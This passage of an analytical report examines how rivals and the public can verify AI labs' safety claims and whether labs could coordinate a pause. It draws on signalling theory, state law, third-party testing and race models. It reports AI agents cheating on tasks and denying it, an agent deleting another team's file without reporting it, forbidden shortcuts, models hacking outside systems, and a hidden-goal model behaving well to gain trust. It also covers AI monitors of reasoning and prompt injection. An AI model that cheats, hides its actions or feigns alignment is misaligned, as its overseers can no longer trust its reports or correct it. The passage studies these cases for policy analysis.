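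Fear of antitrust law could stop labs from making such promises at all. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even if their cooperation would be legal. An agreement to pause is probably legally riskier than sharing test results, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the law allows.

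### When silence is bad news

If outsiders could verify safety claims, a lab that said nothing would look bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that silence counts against people in models where they "can withhold information but not lie", in the words of *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

Suppose an outside body measures each lab's safety level from 0 to 1 and gives the lab a certificate that it can't forge. If every lab kept its certificate private, customers would assume the average, 0.5, so every lab above 0.5 would publish. Customers would then assume that a silent lab was at about 0.25, so labs between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This continues until only a lab at the very bottom has nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can infer that a silent lab has a very low safety level.

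The argument fails if nobody can check the evidence. A lab at 0.1 could then publish the same certificate as a lab at 0.9, so rivals could no longer rely on the certificate to tell them apart.

It also fails if some labs have no evidence to publish. Suppose a fraction *q* of labs have no result, perhaps because their checks are running late, and customers can't tell them from labs that are hiding one. By this reference's own calculation, labs with a result publish it only if it is above

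√q/(1 + √q).

A lab with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that is still waiting for its result. If 1% of labs have no result, the rest hide results below 0.09. The cut-off rises to 0.33 if 25% have none, and to 0.41 if 50% have none. A backlog of unchecked claims therefore delays results and makes silence less informative.

Labs have other innocent reasons for silence. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers can redact the safety documents California requires, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Scientists are also used to failures going unreported. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite evidence that researchers are 60% less likely to write up a study with null results than one with statistically significant results.

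### When a safety report costs almost nothing

A costly signal, one that takes money or effort to send, can be believable when words alone aren't. In the economist Michael Spence's best-known example, able workers find studying easier, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. This works if the degree would take a less able worker more money or effort than the better job is worth.

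A long, detailed safety report used to signal that a lab's model was safe. Suppose customers would pay a lab $10 million more for a safe model than for an unsafe one. A careful lab spends $6 million making its model safe and another $2 million writing up the evidence. A careless lab has no evidence, and would have to spend $12 million inventing hundreds of pages that experts would find convincing. Only the careful lab profits from publishing a report, so customers can trust the report.

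Now suppose AI can write either report for almost nothing, so both labs publish one. If half of all labs are careful, customers who can't tell the reports apart will pay only $5 million extra for any model that comes with one.

| Extra profit, in millions of dollars | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| **A report is expensive to write** | 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 | 0 (a fake would lose 2) |
| **A report costs almost nothing** | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 |

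The careful lab now loses money on its safety work. If it stops that work, the average model becomes less safe, and customers stop paying extra for reports. George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls with it.

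A signal separates the labs only if faking it costs more than the $10 million the fake would bring in. The report would not meet that condition even if a fake still cost six times as much as an honest one.

Customers can use AI too, which may make fake reports easier to catch. A reviewing agent could rerun the reported tests or look for inconsistent numbers. This would do more to help customers trust a report on benchmark scores than one arguing that a model has no hidden goals, where there is much less to rerun.

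Some signals remain expensive even with AI. For example, a lab could promise to pay customers $60 million if its model caused serious harm. If a careful lab's risk of causing such harm is 2% and a careless lab's is 20%, the promise would cost the careful lab $1.2 million on average and the careless one $12 million, so the careless lab would not make it. But customers can collect only if they notice the harm and the lab can afford to pay.

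Companies can also learn from what their rivals abandon. Krieger (2021), cited by Bobtcheff and colleagues, found that drug companies are more likely to drop a project after a rival abandons one based on similar technology, even though the rival's exit leaves them with less competition. OpenAI's rivals could likewise learn from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that the company's safety tests can stop a release. This makes OpenAI's claims about the models it does release somewhat more believable, though it doesn't show how many faults the tests miss.

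### When the lab does not know either

In all these models, the sender knows the truth. But a lab with an unvalidated finding from an automated researcher has only been told that its fix works. If such findings are right 60% of the time, an honest lab that announces every one will be right 60% of the time. It might even offer the $60 million guarantee, because it believes its model is safe.

The AI agent's own report to the lab may also be unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI measures cheating with an AI monitor that reads a model's full record of reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A lab can read these records and an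 outsider usually can't, so the lab still knows more than its rivals, but its public claim can't be more reliable than the evidence behind it.

### Fines and reputation

Two American states have made some false safety claims illegal. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's text, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

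New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The fines are small compared with OpenAI's revenue, which at its reported run rate of about $50 billion a year comes to $1 million roughly every ten minutes. California lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York made a similar cut, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the new maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

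A damaged reputation could cost a lab much more than a fine. Suppose a false claim would earn a lab $10 million, and exposure would cost it $40 million in lost business. Lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If exposure also guaranteed a $1 million fine, the threshold would fall to 24.4%. With the original $10 million fine, it would fall to 20%. The investigation might deter a lab more than the fine, because it could force the lab to hand over documents that rivals and customers would otherwise never see.

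Reputation works best for claims that events soon prove true or false. Customers would find out within days if a model often crashed, but they might never learn that it had hidden goals. A lab that expects the next model to decide the race also has less reason to care what people will think of it afterwards.

The law's ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California Assembly analysis. A lab could use this defence if it believed its automated researchers, and a court would have to decide whether relying on unvalidated findings was reasonable. If courts decided it wasn't, the law would give labs a reason to validate findings before announcing them.

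SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also give labs a reason to say less. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish their risk assessments for new models, but for risks from internal use, they only have to give the state confidential summaries. Rivals therefore learn nothing from those summaries, even though a lab is likely to use automated researchers internally long before it sells access to them.

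### Tests by rivals and outsiders

Outsiders don't have to rely on a lab's description of a model if they can test the model themselves. In a 2025 pilot exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran alignment tests on the other's models. Felstead argues that such testing can find dangerous behaviour that a single lab would miss because of its blind spots.

A lab gains if customers think badly of a rival's model, so customers may discount its criticism of that model, but its praise is hard to dismiss. Two labs that test each other could also be lenient, each hoping for a good report in return. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share some safety information. Felstead notes that very few details about this sharing are public.

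An outside tester has less reason to favour one lab over another. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

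The cheating rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker can separate the best models from the worst, but it is little help in judging small differences near the top. A customer who had heard every lab describe its agents as trustworthy would learn a lot from these results.

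The tracker also shows that a model can do well on one safety test and worse on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, but they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the tracker, each lab could advertise only its best test result and still be telling the truth.

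A low score on a private test may still be misleading. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, but it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in peralice's experiment. The tasks were different, so the results don't conflict, but a model that rarely cheats in one set of situations may cheat often in another. Keeping the questions private also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test.

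Gray Swan may have a conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

### What outsiders can learn about alignment research

These tests measure how a finished model behaves now, while claims about alignment research concern what caused the behaviour and whether it will last. Suppose Lab A announces that a new training method halves cheating. Gray Swan could confirm that Lab A's latest model cheats half as often as the previous one, but Lab A will have changed many other things between the two. To test the method, somebody has to train the same model with and without it.

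Lab B could check lab A's safety claim if A handed over the method, but B could then use the method too. A might accept that if it cared more about preventing a disaster than about staying ahead, or if the method had little commercial value. Otherwise, A would do better to give access to outsiders who don't build competing models. The four organisations that began evaluating OpenAI's alignment work in November 2026 are better placed to check research claims than a public tracker is, if they can see the failed experiments and choose what to rerun.

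A lab can also make a research claim easier to check by publishing a prediction. Before training its next model, A could state how much the method will lower the cheating rate on Gray Swan's private questions. A lab whose method didn't work would risk being publicly wrong. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since the score might improve for other reasons, but A could keep the method secret.

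A model's cheating rate is also some evidence about its deeper alignment. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misalignment. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to doubt a lab's claim that it has solved alignment. A low rate is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a model with a hidden goal might avoid cheating on small tasks so that people would trust it with bigger ones.

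None of these methods can verify the claim that a model would not deceive its developers when it mattered. A court could punish a lab for lying about its evidence, and outside assessors could find errors in its experiments. But even if the lab is honest and its experiments are sound, a rival learns only that the lab believes the claim and has some evidence for it.

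## Would labs wait if each could see the others waiting?

Labs would be more willing to wait if they could see their rivals waiting, provided they fear the danger enough to want a joint pause. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why it is so hard for companies to stop together when they all want to.

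### Two firms that can stop only once

In the model, two firms develop AI at the same speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology, fall with its rival's, and continue after it stops developing. A disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or risk of disaster at any given moment, depends only on the most advanced system and disappears once both firms have stopped.

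A firm that continues a little longer raises all its future profits but also risks losing them. If its rival had stopped for good, the firm would continue only while its profits were growing at a higher rate than the hazard, which is the rate at which it risks losing them. In one of the paper's examples, with time counted in years, a firm that pulls ahead of an evenly matched rival raises its profits at a rate of 80% a year. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year, so it reaches 80% after about 3.5 years.

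If each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither will go past the point where it gains nothing by continuing, even against a rival that has stopped for good. Once both firms reach that point, if one stops, the other will see this and stop too. The first firm can predict this response, so it knows that stopping will end the danger without putting it behind.

A firm whose rival had never started would stop sooner, after about 1.9 years in the same example, because it would have less market share left to win. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms can see each other perfectly, the more advanced one always stops between these two points.

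If the hazard stays below the growth rate of profits, each firm would carry on even after seeing the other stop, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's and Amodei's answers suggest they think they are in a different situation, where each would stop if the rest did.

### When news of a stop arrives late

In practice, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after some delay, called the detection lag. During this lag, a firm that stops first makes no progress while its rival's technology improves, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing.

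In a second example from the paper, a firm's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year, and the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. The hazard is constant at 100% a year, so a disaster would arrive after one year on average. Each firm is worth ten years of its current profits if both stop now, but only 1.2 years if both race forever.

A firm that stops first is worth 9.1 years of profits if its rival takes a month on average to notice, and 4.7 if the rival takes a year. If the rival never notices, the firm that stops is worth 0.7, less than if it had kept racing. When the average lag is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worse than racing forever, so racing until disaster strikes is a Nash equilibrium, even though both firms would be far better off if both stopped.

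Fast detection rules out endless racing, but it still leaves each firm tempted to stop second. A firm that waits until it has seen its rival stop gets a slightly better product and never pauses alone. With a one-month lag, stopping second instead of first is worth about 5% of the firm's value in this example. But each month in which both firms keep racing costs each of them about 6%, so neither can gain by waiting for long.

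A shorter detection lag reduces the advantage of stopping second, while the loss from each extra month stays the same. The firms therefore stop later than they would under perfect observation, but on average the delay is at most some multiple of the lag. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under fairly mild conditions, this holds in every equilibrium once detection is fast enough.

### How much trust it takes

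So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational and would stop if it learned that the other had stopped. Now suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a firm that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Both firms can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. The table shows how much trust each option requires, using the paper's formulas with the numbers from the last example. The lags and the conversion into percentages are this report's own.

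| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | 8% | 24% |
| **1 year** | 12% | 11% |
| **6 months** | 18% | 8% |
| **1 month** | 52% | 5% |

With a three-year lag, the outcome depends on the chance each firm gives its rival of being rational. Below 8%, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8% and 24%, rational firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium, and so is their never stopping. Above 24%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms might still both hold out, but the chance that they do so forever is at most the square of the ratio of the odds at the 24% threshold to the actual odds. If each firm gives its rival a 50% chance of being rational, that upper limit is about 10%.

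If firms learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, stopping first is easier because the rival will follow sooner. But stopping together on an agreed date is harder. A firm that can find out within a month whether its rival really stopped loses little by carrying on until it knows. Both firms may reason this way, and then neither stops.

Shortening the lag can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 9% chance that its rival is rational. With a three-year lag, they can stop together. With a one-year lag, they don't trust each other enough to stop together or to stop first, so they race until disaster. With a six-month lag, each would be willing to stop first.

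These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing. Labs that fear a disaster less need more trust in each other to stop. Suppose instead that the hazard is 25% a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 10%, and the discount rate is 15%. With a one-month lag, a firm then needs 30% trust to stop first and 98% to stop on an agreed date.

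### A pause that can end

Labs A and B are considering waiting eight weeks for a check, a much smaller step than giving up development for good. Fudenberg and Koh leave out firms that stop and later restart, because restraining such firms over time is a different problem.

In some ways a temporary pause is easier. If A pauses and finds after a week that B hasn't, A can resume, having lost about a week. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that misjudges its rival and stops first cannot undo the result. But knowing that B has paused is also less useful to A, because B could resume the next day, so A would have to keep watching for the whole eight weeks.

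How much the lag matters also depends on the length of the pause. An overshoot of two months is small compared with a race that would otherwise never end. But if A takes eight weeks to find out what B is doing, B can skip the entire check before A notices. For a short pause, labs would need to learn what the others are doing within days.

In the model, a firm is either developing or not, but labs would also need to know what a rival is doing while it waits. A lab waiting for validation might keep most of its chips busy with other work, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra, so an outsider watching its data centres might see no pause. A lab could also stop a training run without checking anything. To know that B was waiting for validation, A would have to know that B's new run and its monitoring did not yet depend on the fix, that somebody independent was testing it, and that B would drop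 the fix if it failed. A could not rely on B's promise to do all this unless somebody could confirm it.

A pause doesn't remove the danger from models already in use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, accounts for this and allows pauses to end. In the paper, each of two firms can change its speed at any time, between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

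If the firms start level with safety, they can both race, or they can both keep pace with safety and avoid the danger completely. Keeping pace makes them both better off if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the average-like hazard they would face by racing, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The right-hand side is the growth in profits that they give up by going slowly. If α is 50% a year, β is 20% and safety moves at half the maximum speed, pacing is better for both when the hazard is above 15% a year.

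Labs may race even if each can see the others waiting. At low hazards, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, and at high hazards only restraint is. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves at close to the maximum rate possible for capability. Automated researchers could therefore speed up safety work a great deal without ending the race.

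The firms also find it harder to keep pace if each can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them. A firm that breaks the arrangement can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is probably the more realistic case for AI labs, since they use models internally before releasing them. A lab that watched only its rivals' public releases would learn too late that one of them had broken its promise.

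### What it costs to wait alone

Gan's model of three labs gives a rough idea of how much a lab would gain by knowing that the others were waiting too. As described earlier, a racing lab in the model accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Fear of losing the market to a rival accounts for 0.075 of that threshold. Another 0.005 arises because each lab ignores the harm to other labs, and 0.0025 comes from impatience for profits.

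The two larger parts reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is three times as responsive to every private reward for speed, including winning the market. If speed no longer helped a lab win the market, labs would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.33%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If labs still raced for the market but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would cut it to 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%.

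The prize matters less if the danger is lower. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, labs that no longer competed for the prize would still spend 5.2% on capability research, more than the 3.1% they would spend if they counted all the danger they created. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

This reference applied Gan's contest to the eight-week check. If one of three equally matched labs waits while the others carry on, its chance of winning the market falls from 33% to 30%. Its expected value falls by about 5%, partly because its profits arrive later. If all three wait, their chances don't change, and each loses only about 0.5% of its expected value. A lab that expects to wait alone therefore needs about eleven times as much extra safety to make waiting worthwhile as a lab that expects the others to wait too.

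A lab would lose that much less by waiting only if it could be sure the others were waiting too. Gan notes that even when the same rule applies to every lab, a lab can improve its chances by secretly going faster. By the same calculation, a secret eight-week lead would raise a lab's chance of winning to 36%.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

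Under the accord, each company agrees to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned.
- An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text Gan quotes, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast a company can develop AI or require companies to publish their audit results.

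Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by going faster. Audits might still make labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would use some of the added safety to speed up, devoting 75% of their computing power to capability research instead of 50%. If a common rule also set their speed, the same safety effort would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

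That result depends on a model in which labs know how much danger they are in, and Gan does not try to judge how well the audits would work. An auditor could help labs A and B in a way the model leaves out, by confirming to each that the other had finished its check. The accord would have to require auditors to report this to rivals, and it doesn't. Labs might exchange this information at the regular meetings, although Gan cites a law firm's warning that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

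News from inside a lab can currently take months to get out. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If rivals learned of those warnings from the newspaper, they took many times longer to find out than an eight-week check would take.

### The calls to slow down

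By the time of the accord, several heads of AI companies had said they wanted to go more slowly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) dates Amodei's essay to Saturday, September 12. Amodei wanted a slowdown partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The letter urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Labs would need those tools before they could rely on one another to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote *An Alien Mind*, has also argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, The Next Web reported.

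In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Statements like these may persuade rivals that a lab would stop if they did, but they are weak evidence, because a lab that meant to keep racing would also want its rivals to believe this. Anthropic's delay of its next model is stronger evidence, because a lab bent on winning would not want to lose the time.

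Some critics think a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Others warn that government intervention could protect the incumbents' profits.

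A leading company would benefit from a rule that kept every company in its current position, whether or not the danger was real, so its call for such a rule is weak evidence about how large the danger is. That is a good reason for outsiders to judge the evidence and set the pace, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Hassabis, Altman and Musk also supported the call while their companies were behind Anthropic in at least some respects, and they had less to gain from keeping the current order.

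The other common reply is that a rival, usually said to be China, would carry on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the investor Marc Andreessen and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who have made this argument. All six companies that signed the accord are American, so even if they kept to it perfectly, they would learn nothing about what Chinese labs were doing.

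The trust model supports this objection if a rival at the same level will never stop, because a lab that stops alone falls behind and remains in danger. The objection is weaker if the rival is some way behind. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always races, but the leader still pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety and waits until either safety or the follower catches up. A follower that refuses to stop limits how long the leader can pause, but a lab with a lead of several months could still complete an eight-week check before the follower caught up.

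Labs can also reduce the need for trust by shortening the check. In the calculation from Gan's contest, a lab that waits alone for two weeks loses a little over 1% of its expected value, compared with 5% for eight weeks. AI can speed up the parts of a check that rerun experiments. But Carlsmith points out that safety work still takes time when AI does it, and a lab that expects its rivals not to wait has a reason to cut that time short.
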